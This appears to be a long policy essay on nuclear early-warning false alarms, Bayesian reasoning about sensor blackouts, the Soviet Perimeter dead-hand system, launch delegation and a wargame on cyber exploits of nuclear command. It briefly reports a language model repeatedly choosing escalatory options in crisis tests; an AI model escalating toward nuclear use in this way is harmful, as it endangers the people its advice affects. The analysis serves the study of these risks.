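Suppose an officer has lost a warning radar and puts the chance of attack at 71 per cent, then sees a green light from the same site. If that light is 20 times more likely when there is no attack than when there is one, the odds of attack fall from 2.5 to 0.125, and the probability falls to about 11 per cent. This calculation works only if the light and the radar don't depend on the same equipment. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force lists the system's reliance on commercial telephone and telegraph lines among its drawbacks.

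It's unclear whether the bomb alarm could have helped in November 1961. The museum says it began operating that year, but NORAD did not declare it operational until 1 September 1962, and the published accounts of the false alarm don't mention it.

Satellites now do this work. In the island war, B could use similar sensors to confirm that no nuclear weapon had exploded at its silent data centre. But the absence of an explosion would be less reassuring than it was at Thule, because A can disable the centre with hackers or conventional missiles and might do so before a nuclear strike. The Soviet dead hand also used sensors to detect nuclear explosions, but there a detected explosion was a condition for retaliating.

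### How working sensors ended false alarms

Officials called off several Cold War alarms because another part of the warning system was working and showed no attack. On 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers displayed a large Soviet attack after a technician loaded a training tape into a live system. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, satellites had not confirmed the attack after six minutes, and officials decided they didn't need to act. In June 1980, a faulty chip caused two more false alerts. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* records that SAC and the Pentagon's command centre suspended their precautions because the missile-warning sensors showed nothing unusual.

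Russia had a similar experience on 25 January 1995. One of its radars detected a rocket off Norway that resembled an American submarine-launched missile, which might have been the first move in a larger attack. Russian nuclear forces went on full alert, and President Boris Yeltsin activated the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear launch. Satellites watching the American missile fields showed no further launches, and Russia's leaders concluded that the alarm was false. The rocket carried instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch, but the message had not reached the right people. If an enemy had blinded those satellites that morning, Yeltsin would have had the radar track but no view of the missile fields to check it against.

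On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite reported five missiles coming from the United States, and checks found that it was working properly. The report was a false alarm caused by sunlight reflecting off clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles. In Bayesian terms, the report was a poor match for a real attack, so it should not have raised the odds of one much. Petrov told his commanders it was a false alarm before he could be sure.

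A plausible innocent explanation for a blackout can calm a state as much as another sensor can. In May 1967 a solar storm disrupted the BMEWS radars, and officers suspected Soviet jamming. According to the University of Colorado Boulder, there were unprecedented solar radio emissions on 23 May, and a bulletin that day forecast a geomagnetic storm. CBS News reported that NORAD's space weather officers were trying to persuade their superiors that the sun was to blame while SAC readied more bombers. A known storm makes a blackout likely even without an attack, so in the illustrative example it moves B from the 71 per cent case towards the 9 per cent case.

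Popular accounts can make these incidents sound more dangerous than they were. In October 1960 the Thule radar picked up echoes from the rising moon. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns to take missiles off high alert, writes that the radar reported dozens of missiles and that NORAD went to its highest alert level. Fryklund mentioned only one missile. Wainstein and colleagues found that the system predicted no impact points and that both NORAD and SAC treated the alarm as false.

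A more basic reason for caution about this record is that no enemy was trying to keep the sensors dark in these cases, so people could repair a line, call an aircraft or consult a satellite within minutes. In a war between A and B, A might well attack the first sensor and then whatever B uses to check it.

### What a model does with missing data

B's data centre is a single point of failure, like the switch in Colorado. Satellite and radar readings may reach it by separate routes, but one set of models processes them all. If A disables the centre, every feed disappears at once. Officers who think the feeds are independent would see what looks like a coordinated attack on the whole warning system.

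The United States tries to avoid relying on one kind of evidence. According to the Nautilus Institute, US Strategic Command judges a possible missile attack by "dual phenomenology", which means checking it with sensors that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radars. Merging their data in a single model would undo part of the benefit of using separate sensors. Lindsay recommends backups and a mix of systems, because identical ones share weaknesses. But backups and mixed systems cost money, are harder to integrate and give staff more information to reconcile.

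A model can also fail while still producing output. When data stop arriving, it may report the gap, repeat the last reading or fill in a typical value. A typical value is often a good guess in peacetime, but in a war the readings may be missing because an attack has begun. The gap is then possible evidence of an attack, and a model that fills it in removes that evidence from its output.

Suppose B's model still displays an empty sky 90 per cent of the time when there is no attack, but also 60 per cent of the time when there is one. If B initially puts the chance of an attack at 5 per cent, this display should lower that estimate only to about 3.4 per cent. An officer who mistakes the display for a view from working sensors would lower it to 0.3 per cent.

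A warning model's stated confidence may not show whether its assessment is reliable. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) note in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that deep neural networks can misidentify false data with high confidence, and that special training only partly fixes this. Older systems that follow hand-written rules do badly in situations their designers didn't foresee. An engineer may have tested a warning model thoroughly with every sensor running and still know little about how it behaves when a third of the sensors are lost.

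Horowitz and colleagues also warn of automation bias, in which people surrender their judgement to a machine. Petrov resisted it, but another officer might not have. Agahi already sees this danger in conventional war. On 28 February 2026, a strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 people, and Agahi cites it as an example of what can happen when users do not adequately check the intelligence behind AI-generated assessments.

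Officers may also stop trusting a system after too many errors. After the false alarm of 1979, Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and complained of complacency in handling them. In the illustrative example, B's officers would raise their estimate from 0.3 back to 5 per cent if they no longer believed an empty screen, and perhaps higher if they had found A's hackers in the network.

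AI could reduce some of these problems. Agahi suggests that it could detect malfunctions from unusual patterns in sensor readings, and compare the heat from a suspected launch with known missile signatures. In 1961, a program that traced both dead lines to the same switch could have ended the alarm almost immediately. Horowitz and colleagues also think that automation, used properly, could make nuclear operations more reliable and give leaders more time. A diagnostic tool would need training on sabotage as well as ordinary breakdowns, or it might classify an attack as a faulty cable.

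Schneider argues that AI can produce a usable picture from the remaining sensors, and this too is persuasive when those sensors are still collecting live data. If B loses two of its five radars, software that combines the other three can recover real information about the sky, but if B loses all five, the software can only extrapolate from past data. An operator needs to know whether the screen is showing live information or an extrapolation.

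### Would a model expect peace?

A broader reason for optimism is the argument from the CSIS game that a model trained on past data should treat war as unlikely. CSIS expects most such models to estimate conditional probabilities instead of jumping to the conclusion that war is imminent. It doesn't rule out a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate faster than people can react, but thinks a human will almost certainly remain involved.

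Such a model starts from a low prior probability of attack. If that prior is 0.1 per cent, even a rare and suspicious blackout raises the estimate only to 4.5 per cent under Bayes' rule. The model would be a useful check on a frightened staff, and it would have been right in every false alarm described above.

This caution is harder to build into a nuclear warning model than the argument implies. No country has data from a large missile attack on a nuclear power, so engineers have to simulate attacks, and they may include many so that the model learns to recognise them. If half of its examples are attacks and nobody corrects for this, the model in effect starts from a 50 per cent probability of attack. After a blackout in a war where blackouts are common, it would then estimate that probability at 66 per cent instead of 9 per cent. Engineers know how to correct for an unrealistic mix, but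 the correction requires a base rate for attacks, and nobody knows the true rate during a war between nuclear powers.

Decades of peace are a poor guide to the likelihood of nuclear attack once A and B are sinking each other's ships. B's leaders might reasonably reject a model that still gave such an attack a near-zero probability. A low prior protects B from false alarms but would also make the model slow to detect a real attack, so engineers in a state with vulnerable missiles have a reason to make it more sensitive.

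The argument also fits some kinds of AI better than others. A model trained on years of radar logs learns mostly from uneventful days. A language model learns from text, and people write far more about the crises that led to war, or nearly did, than about the quiet weeks in between. This may be one reason Qwen2 chose the escalatory option so often in CSIS's later tests. If B's leaders lose their radar picture and ask a language model what the loss means, they shouldn't assume it has learned how rare war is.

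## The Soviet dead hand: how it worked and what would set it off

A blackout might badly frighten State B's leaders, but it would not have been enough to trigger Perimeter, the Soviet dead hand. By most accounts, it could launch only after the leadership had switched it on, its command post had lost contact with Moscow, and detectors had registered nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Most accounts add that a few officers in a bunker still had to decide to launch.

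### Why Moscow wanted it

Soviet leaders expected to have very little time to judge a missile warning and had poor means of checking one. Unlike the United States, the Soviet Union could not count on two kinds of sensor detecting the same attack, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019), a website run by the nuclear researcher Pavel Podvig. Soviet designers had to assume that the first warheads might land before anyone in Moscow had made a decision. Podvig explains in *Is the Dead Hand back?* (2026) that, from the early 1970s, Soviet forces therefore planned mainly to absorb an attack and then retaliate.

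That plan would fail if the attack killed the few people authorized to order retaliation. David Hoffman, a journalist who wrote *The Dead Hand*, a history of the period, told Daily Kos (2009) that Soviet leaders began to fear decapitation in the late 1970s, when NATO was preparing to put Pershing II missiles in Western Europe. Work on Perimeter had begun in 1974, so the Pershings can't have been the original reason for it, but they made the problem more urgent.

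The leaders' temperament may also have mattered. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) recounts a general's memory of a 1972 exercise in which Leonid Brezhnev had to press a button. Brezhnev trembled and asked the defence minister whether this was "definitely an exercise". There was an obvious attraction in a system that let such a leader prepare for retaliation but leave the final order to someone else.

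Much of what outsiders know about Perimeter comes from Colonel Valery Yarynich, a communications specialist who worked on it. West Hawaii Today (2012) describes how he proved that a radio signal could get out of a command post being built inside a mountain, and was then assigned to perfect a "troubled system, partially automatic", for retaliating after an attack that wiped out the Soviet leadership. Perimeter went on combat duty in January 1985.

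### The sequence, step by step

Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command, revealed the system to the public in 1993. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, and *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a reference book that Podvig edited, describe its workings in most detail. Together with Yarynich's account, they give roughly this sequence:

1. The supreme commander issues a "preliminary command", which connects the command system's links and makes a launch physically possible. The General Staff sends a radio bunker part of the codes that unlock the missiles. This can happen after a missile warning or, in a crisis, before one.
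2. Equipment at the command post checks whether it is still in contact with the leadership. If it is, the crew waits for orders.
3. Detectors check for nuclear explosions on national territory, using ground shock, light, radiation and air pressure.
4. If contact is gone and the detectors have registered explosions, a small crew can launch the command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads.
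5. A buried low-frequency antenna sends the order to the rockets, which may be as far as 600 miles away.
6. The rockets fly over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, broadcasting the launch order and its codes.
7. Missiles that have survived in their silos launch without any action by their own crews. Later versions of the system can also reach mobile missiles, submarines and bombers.

Steps 1 to 4 amount to a single logical test:

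launch = activated AND contact lost AND explosions detected AND crew acts

If any condition is not met, the rockets stay in their silos. Yarynich told *Wired* in 2009 that the system would also shut itself off, on the assumption that the leaders were alive, if the link to the General Staff still worked and perhaps 15 minutes to an hour passed without further signs of attack.

Podvig uses "Perimeter" only for the rockets and their communications, which are one of several ways to deliver a launch order. He uses "dead hand" for the whole approach, including the reserve command posts, some of which are airborne. Most other writers use either name for the whole approach.

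### The test of 13 November 1984

American intelligence tracked two long-range Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart that day, and the test looked unremarkable. Blair later worked out what had happened by interviewing Russians who had designed and operated the system. American officials confirmed important details.

The General Staff began the exercise by sending an activation message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station in the Moscow military district. The station sent a launch order to an SS-20 missile at the Kapustin Yar test site, which engineers had adapted to carry a radio. As the SS-20 flew within range of the missile fields in Kazakhstan, it relayed the order from space. An SS-18, one of the largest Soviet missiles, then launched from its silo toward a target area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

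This is good evidence that the relay worked, from the radio station to a missile more than a thousand kilometres away. It is much weaker evidence that the trigger worked, because the General Staff was alive and running the exercise, and there were no nuclear explosions across the Soviet Union to test the detectors. Underground nuclear tests could have helped engineers calibrate the seismic detectors, but they could not show how the whole sensor network would behave in a war, with cities burning and cables broken.

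### How automatic was it?

Blair wrote in 1993 that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was totally automated. *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (Khodorkovsky, 2026) reports that Yarynich, who had been Blair's source, later stressed that the people in the protected command post made the final decision. Hoffman's book supports Yarynich's account. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* draws on that book to describe three duty officers in a spherical bunker who would decide whether to fire the command rockets once the other conditions were met.

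Former Soviet officials disagreed with one another in interviews an American contractor conducted for the Pentagon. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), which the National Security Archive later published, contains the transcripts and notes.

| Official | Former role | What he said about an automatic trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Varfolomei Korobushin | Senior staff officer, Strategic Rocket Forces | It existed, and leaders would activate it only in a crisis |
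| Vitalii Kataev | Communist Party adviser on strategic arms | It was operational by the early 1980s; leaders would switch it on by hand, and sensors would then fire the rockets |
| Andrian Danilevich | General Staff adviser on doctrine | The military explored the idea and stopped because it was too dangerous and unreliable |
| Viktor Surikov | Deputy director of a missile institute | His team designed it and two superiors approved it, but the General Staff rejected it |

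Surikov told Hines that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, had rejected the design on Korobushin's advice. Yet Korobushin himself had told Hines months earlier that the system existed. Perhaps Korobushin was describing the version with a human crew and Hines took it for the fully automatic one. Hines prepared the Surikov record from notes, so a small difference in wording could easily have disappeared.

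A document from 1985 is more persuasive than these recollections. In it, Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party's department for military industry, complained that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received enough attention. He wanted leaders to activate the system in a crisis. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2006) published the text and concluded that the Soviet Union never built such a system. Podvig now thinks the equipment could have run in an automatic mode in the 1980s, but that the military did not operate it that way.

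Designers had also considered a trigger without explosion detectors. Under the original plan, the leadership could activate the command post in advance, and the rockets would launch automatically unless an order to stop arrived within a set time. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* reports that the planners dropped this idea because they might not have been able to stop the process once it began.

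The crew may not provide much protection either. Podvig asks whether having an officer turn a key on seeing a red light is any different from wiring the light's signal straight to the launch circuit. Hoffman thought that officers, "if well drilled, would naturally push the button". Yarynich was more hopeful. He called the crew a "last layer of sanity" and doubted that they would see any point in retaliating with half the world already destroyed.

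One incident from the 1970s supports Yarynich's view. The command centre of the Rocket Forces sent a preliminary command by mistake, and only one missile division carried it out, because the others recognised the error. But those officers were working in peacetime and had many colleagues in the same position. The bunker crew would have lost contact with the people best able to correct a mistake, and no other division's caution could make up for their error. The crew would be a real check only if they had information that had not come through the same instruments as the red light.

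### What Russia has now

In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed that Perimeter was still in service. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of those forces, said in November 2018 that it had been modernised, according to an Interfax report translated in Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* He also warned that it might become ineffective if the United States put missiles in Europe again. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that President Putin had urged officials to keep upgrading nuclear command systems "no matter how modern and advanced they may be today".

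In the summer of 2025, former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev invoked the Dead Hand as a public threat in an online quarrel with President Trump. On 1 August Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to reposition in response. Medvedev gave no sign that the system's status had changed, so his post is mainly evidence of how Russian politicians use its reputation.

The newest information is from September 2026. *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (Danwatch, 2026), an investigation by a Danish outlet and two partners, used Russian procurement records to trace construction at Object 1335, a command post inside Kosvinsky Kamen mountain in the Urals. Between 2018 and 2024, the military bought enough steel for three Eiffel Towers and more than 600 kilometres of electric cable. One expert quoted in *Russia Has Modernised the "Perimeter" Nuclear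 Retaliation System* (Esina, 2026) linked the work to the bunker-busting bombs that the United States has used in Iran. If the expert is right, Russia strengthened its nuclear retaliation system partly because of a conventional threat to its command posts.

Podvig accepts that there was a major upgrade but rejects the word "reactivated". A chronology of the site, found by one of Danwatch's partners, persuaded him that Russia had never shut it down. He regards a command post that can survive an attack as a normal part of a nuclear force, not a sign of paranoia.

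Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who helped develop Perimeter and returned to work on it in the mid-2000s, made the more troubling claim that Russia could now retaliate in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. In the automated mode, a person makes the final decision. Khodorkovsky, an exiled critic of the Kremlin, interprets the automatic mode as needing no further human decision after activation. Podvig replies that this option is not entirely new and makes little difference at a reserve command post. Nobody outside the Russian government knows which mode it would select in a crisis, or whether it has ever decided.

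Russian commentators still describe more than one condition for Perimeter to act. On 28 September the military analyst Mikhail Khodaryonok said it would act when there was no contact with the leadership and the enemy had already carried out nuclear strikes on Russia, according to Tyulyubaeva's (2026) report for state television, *Expert Khodaryonok Explains the Purpose of Russia's "Perimeter" System*.

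### Could blinding set it off?

Suppose State B has a copy of Perimeter when State A attacks B's algorithms and data links.

| Condition | Can A's conventional attack bring it about? |
|---|---|
| Activation | Indirectly, by frightening B's leaders into ordering it |
| Contact lost | Yes, if A cuts or jams the links to the command post |
| Explosions detected | Only if something produces false readings or a nuclear weapon really explodes |
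| Crew acts | No, but a crew that trusts its instruments has little reason to refuse |

The table does not include the loss of early-warning satellites and radars, because Perimeter's final test depended on different sensors. Under the ordinary Soviet procedure, losing them would have made launching slightly harder. The supreme commander could not give the launch order without a "missile attack" signal, which normally came from the early-warning system. If the system sent no signal, the central command post would have had to generate one by hand, on the orders of both the supreme commander and the defence minister.

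Losing early warning matters more for activating the system. With forces already on high alert, the supreme commander could issue the preliminary command without any missile warning. A leader who had just lost the warning radars and feared losing communications next would have a strong reason to issue it. If A then cut B's communications to protect another convoy, two of the four conditions would hold before any nuclear weapon had exploded.

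The explosion detectors are the main barrier at that point. An earthquake produces no flash, and a burning ammunition depot gives off light and shock but no burst of nuclear radiation, so a system that requires several kinds of reading should reject both. Published accounts list the sensors but don't establish how many had to register an explosion. If their readings pass through one computer, a single fault or intruder could produce all the signs at once, much as one telephone switch cut off two supposedly separate lines in 1961. RAND counts a false attack warning from the Dead Hand among three main routes to an inadvertent nuclear conflict involving Russia.

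Even perfect detectors could mislead the crew, because a real nuclear explosion need not be part of an all-out attack. It could come from a third country, an accident with one of B's own warheads, or B's missile defences if they use nuclear interceptors, as Moscow's long did. A might also have used one small nuclear weapon against an airfield, hoping to keep the war limited. The detectors would be right that an explosion had occurred, but the crew could not ask anyone whether the other cities were still standing. A campaign against B's communications that carried a modest risk before the first nuclear explosion could therefore become extremely dangerous after it.

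The chance of a mistaken launch in a crisis is the product of four probabilities, each one assuming that the earlier conditions have been met:

P(launch) = P(activated) × P(contact lost) × P(false explosion readings) × P(crew acts)

With invented figures for a tense but quiet crisis, this might be 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000. An intense campaign against B's networks could raise every term at once. If the terms rose to 0.8, 0.5, 0.02 and 0.9, the result would be 0.0072, or about one in 140. The real values are unknown, but four safeguards may give much less protection than their number suggests, because the same attack can weaken all of them.

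Perimeter as the Soviets deployed it is therefore an imperfect model for the spiral the CSIS researchers described. The rejected design with a time limit fits their warning better, because once B had activated it, A could have set it off just by cutting the line that carried the order to stop.

### Did it buy time?

Perimeter was fast and automated in steps 5 to 7, in which rockets would carry the order across a continent and missiles would launch without their crews. The trigger was slow by comparison because it could not operate until nuclear weapons had exploded.

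Yarynich argued that this delay was the purpose. A leader who received a doubtful warning could activate the system and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if the warning proved true and Moscow was destroyed. The *Wired* article, quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, says the Soviets built a system "to deter themselves". Aleksandr Zheleznyakov, another of the magazine's Russian sources, said the point was "to cool down all these hotheads".

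The launch threshold from the discussion of blackouts, C/(C + L), shows how this might work. If the loss from waiting (L) is a third of the harm from a mistaken launch (C), the threshold is 75 per cent. Suppose two-thirds of that loss comes from missiles that would survive but have nobody left to fire them. Perimeter removes that part, so L falls to a ninth of C and the threshold rises to 90 per cent. Some pressure to launch early remains because Perimeter doesn't protect missiles from being destroyed in their silos.

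Gennady Khromov, who worked with the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission from the 1960s, supported this reading in handwritten notes on Podvig's book. He distinguished three kinds of strike: launching on warning, launching under attack after the first warheads have landed, and retaliating after the attack is over. He maintained that the Soviet Union never relied on launch on warning. Leaders would use the minutes before impact to prepare, and could order a launch under attack only after nuclear explosions on their territory. To make this possible, engineers in the 1980s hardened the largest missiles, including their electronics, to fly through the effects of nuclear blasts.

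If Khromov was right, the false alarm that Stanislav Petrov dismissed in 1983 and the Norwegian rocket of 1995 were less dangerous than people usually believe, because nobody would have launched on a warning alone. But other insiders contradict him. Surikov told Hines that the basic Soviet posture was pre-emption, because knowledgeable officials did not trust their systems to survive an attack and respond. Burr and Savranskaya summarise evidence that defence leaders came to emphasise launch on warning more. *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* concedes that Putin has described a scenario that looks like launch on warning, and that outsiders don't really know whether Russia has that option today.

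Perimeter's designers had some interest in presenting it as stabilizing, and there is no record of a Soviet leader deciding to wait because of it. The argument that it made waiting less risky is still sound, and Khromov's account of the preliminary command independently supports it. But Perimeter could not stop a frightened leader from choosing another option.

The benefit also depends on B's leaders trusting the backup. If they learn that A's hackers have been inside the network connecting the bunker to the rockets, they can no longer assume that retaliation will happen without them. Attacking the dead hand would then restore the pressure to launch early that the system was supposed to relieve.

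Podvig is more concerned about automation at an earlier stage, where staff assess warning data and leaders decide whether to issue the preliminary command. Software already does part of the assessment. An error there could switch on the system, leaving only the later conditions to prevent a launch.

### The trouble with a secret deterrent

A threat cannot deter an adversary who doesn't know about it. Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) joked about this problem, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) took its title from the joke when Perimeter received new publicity. Belyakov also saw the problem, and his 1985 proposal included notifying the adversary when the automatic system was turned on.

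Secrecy makes more sense if Perimeter was meant to reassure Soviet leaders. It could do that whether or not Washington knew about it, and an enemy who knew where the radio bunker was could have targeted it. But an American commander who did not know that silence from Moscow was one of the conditions for a launch had one less reason to leave Soviet communications alone.

The objection is much weaker now than it was in 1993, because the system's existence is public knowledge. It is still secret whether the system is on and whether a person must still act. A would most need to know these two facts during a war, and B could not easily prove either.

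The United States and Britain prepared for the loss of their leaders in other ways. The American Emergency Rocket Communications System, retired in 1991, also used rockets to broadcast launch orders, but people had to launch them and missile crews had to carry out the orders. Blair thought the closer American equivalent was the authority given in advance to senior commanders, which involved "less technical gadgetry". Britain relies on letters of last resort, which each prime minister writes by hand to the commanders of the missile submarines. The commanders may open the letters only if an attack has destroyed the British government. The instructions may be to retaliate, hold fire, or use their own judgement. Britain announces that the letters exist but keeps their contents secret. Because the submarines are hard to find, their commanders have time to confirm that London has been destroyed.

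## Why states that fear a disabling attack delegate or automate launch

Britain's letters, the American authorisations and the Soviet command rockets all made retaliation possible after the leaders' deaths, but they also gave a few officers the means to start a nuclear war. If State B fears that A is about to cut off its capital, its leaders have to weigh the risk of being unable to retaliate against the risk that an officer will start a war without their approval.

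### Always and never

Nuclear weapons must always fire when a legitimate leader orders it, even after a surprise attack, and must never fire otherwise. Specialists call this the always/never dilemma. Codes, locks and two-person rules make a wrongful launch harder, but a failure in any of them could prevent a leader from retaliating. Horowitz and colleagues quote Scott Sagan's verdict that meeting both demands is effectively "impossible". Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, add civilian control as a third demand, because the weapons could work perfectly and still be controlled by the wrong people.

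Some invented numbers show how a threat to command shifts the balance. Suppose that each person with authority to launch has a 50 per cent chance of surviving an attack with working communications, and a 0.1 per cent chance of launching wrongly during a crisis. If these chances are independent, then with n such people

chance of being able to retaliate = 1 − 0.5ⁿ

chance of a wrongful launch = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

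| People who can order a launch | Able to retaliate | Wrongful launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 0.3% |
| 7 | 99.2% | 0.7% |
| 15 | 99.997% | 1.5% |

Most of the benefit of delegating launch authority comes from the first few people who receive it, while the risk keeps growing at much the same rate with each person added. If B's leader had a 99 per cent chance of surviving and staying in contact, delegating to others could raise the chance of retaliating by at most one percentage point. When A attacks B's communications, the leader's chance of doing so falls, and delegation begins to look worthwhile.

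The table makes delegation look better than it is. Several commanders may depend on one communications link, so a single attack could cut them all off. The benefit also arises only if a nuclear attack comes, whereas B risks a wrongful launch in every crisis. Delegation deters A only if A knows or suspects that B's commanders could act alone.

### How the United States delegated

In May 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower authorised American commanders to use nuclear weapons if there was clearly no time to get a decision from him or a successor. He wrote parts of the instructions himself, and later asked his defence secretary to brief the commanders so that all were "of one mind as to the letter and the spirit" of the instructions. Feaver and Geers report that up to seven senior commanders held this authority between his administration and Gerald Ford's in the 1970s.

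General Curtis LeMay, who ran Strategic Air Command before Thomas Power, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they left the ground. That would have been a first strike on his own judgement, possibly while Washington was intact and reachable by telephone. Power, who lost contact with his warning radars for four minutes in 1961, told Congress that he had "conditional authority" to use nuclear weapons. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, NATO's commander had advance permission to use them if the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe.

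A plan called Furtherance applied if the President had died or could not be found. In some circumstances it provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. In October 1968 Lyndon Johnson's advisers recommended letting commanders respond against one country alone, and allowing only conventional weapons in response to a conventional attack. The second recommendation implies that the existing orders allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack. If so, they required less evidence than Perimeter, which waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

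Delegating launch authority through written instructions had advantages over the alternatives. The legal line of succession runs through the Vice President and the leaders of Congress to the cabinet, and few of them would know the war plans. If command passed automatically down the military hierarchy, the country could have several acting commanders-in-chief as communications links failed and recovered. Written instructions keep legal authority with the President, who can make them as narrow as he likes. They also cost almost nothing compared with a communications system that could survive every attack.

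The weak point in delegation is the commander, who may have to act without Washington. He can't depend on codes that only Washington holds, so he needs everything required to issue a valid order. His subordinates then couldn't tell an unauthorised order from an authorised one. Presidents also have to decide how far down the ranks to delegate and how to take the authority back when contact returns during a war. Feaver and Geers find the case for delegation strongest for nuclear air-defence missiles, which crews had to fire quickly and which would have exploded mainly over the United States and Canada. Eisenhower worried about delegating even these, because an American officer's decision could endanger an ally's territory.

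In 1976 the government reportedly planned to withdraw some or all of these authorities. The public doesn't know whether any remain. No commander launched a nuclear weapon under them, but this is limited evidence that they were safe. If each of the seven commanders had a 2 per cent annual risk of launching wrongfully, the chance of no such launch in 19 years would still have been about 7 per cent (7 × 19 = 133 commander-years; 0.98¹³³ ≈ 0.07). Most of those years were also fairly calm, so they provide little evidence of how commanders would behave in a crisis.

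### The International Crisis Wargame

The American documents show what a government arranged in advance, while *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) examines what people do when they learn during a crisis that an enemy can disable their nuclear command. The study's International Crisis Wargame had 580 players in 115 teams. The players ranged from students to a former head of state, and more than half had at least 15 years of professional experience.

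Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of Our State, which was equal in strength to its nuclear-armed neighbour, Other State. In the first scenario, Other State stirred up an uprising in part of Our State's territory, declared the region its own and said it would defend it by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the second, Other State invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first.

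The researchers randomly varied whether each team had an exploit and whether it had a vulnerability, which produced four conditions. The exploit was a way into Other State's nuclear command that would probably succeed and would stop that state from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown period. The vulnerability gave Other State the same kind of access to the team's own nuclear command, and nobody knew how to close it.

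| Condition | Nuclear alert, scenario 1 | Used exploit, scenario 1 | Used exploit, scenario 2 | Used nuclear weapons, scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | About half the exploit-only rate | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | None provided | None provided | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | None provided | None provided | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9 per cent did, and all of them had an exploit. Exploits were also associated with a higher level of alert. Almost 90 per cent of the teams with an exploit put their nuclear forces on alert in the second scenario, and the teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to do so.

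The exploit seems to have encouraged teams to attack Other State's nuclear forces. Forty-three teams described such a campaign in their written plans for the second scenario. Of these, 39 relied on a cyberattack against nuclear command, and 19 of those combined it with attacks by other means, such as air strikes. Just over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway. Many players considered the exploit less escalatory than other options because it was covert. They also tended to trust the exploit and play down the vulnerability, although the two handouts described the uncertainties in nearly identical words.

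Among players whose team had a vulnerability and no exploit, 60 per cent said in the first scenario that the vulnerability made them more restrained about nuclear use, and 48 per cent said so in the second. Some explained that they doubted their weapons would work.

Other vulnerable teams tried to compensate for the weakness. One planned to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces". Another wanted to protect its nuclear command by bringing it to an "autonomous level". A third authorized lower commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons for a nuclear attack or a successful attack on nuclear command, and intended to tell Other State it had done so. A fourth would announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could retaliate on its own if Our State suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war.

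Schneider and colleagues write that "many teams" turned to delegation or automation, but they give no number. The plans show that people will take this step under pressure, but not how often.

The third team's orders are especially dangerous because they do not require a nuclear explosion before commanders launch. The team wrote them in the first scenario, when 45 per cent of the exploit-only teams were already willing to attack nuclear command. If it had faced one of those willing teams, its commanders would have had orders to answer a covert cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

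Delegation could also undo the caution of players who held back because their weapons might not fire, since local commanders could then fire them. It would also remove the restraining influence of colleagues. In one team, a head of state who pushed for nuclear use reported being "overruled and impeached", but a commander acting alone in a bunker would have no cabinet to intervene.

### How far the game's results reach

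The vulnerability could have cut players off from their forces and prevented Our State from launching, but it didn't affect early warning, so they could still see what Other State was doing. They also learned of the danger from intelligence and had time to discuss it, whereas B's leaders might learn of it when their warning systems failed. Blinded leaders could be less patient than these players were.

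The groups were also small. Ninety-seven teams played the second scenario, or about 24 in each condition, so 21 per cent is five or six teams and 11 per cent is about three. Chance could easily account for that gap. The evidence linking exploits to nuclear use is stronger. If half the teams had exploits and these made no difference, the chance that all nine teams that used nuclear weapons would have had them is about 0.5⁹, or one in 500.

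The finding that no vulnerable team used nuclear weapons is less certain than it looks. Even if 12 per cent of such teams would use them, a group of 24 would show no nuclear use about one time in twenty. Schneider and colleagues also made the exploit more powerful than a real one is likely to be, to maximise its chance of affecting decisions. And because nobody played Other State, no team had to deal with a response to its attack or its delegation orders.

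### Threats that no leader can take back

A state may also automate launch to gain bargaining power. In a game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel gains an advantage because the other driver can see that the first can no longer swerve. Nuclear threats over limited stakes are hard to believe because the leader who makes them can still back down, and probably will, since carrying them out could be suicidal. A computer programmed to launch would do so regardless of the consequences.

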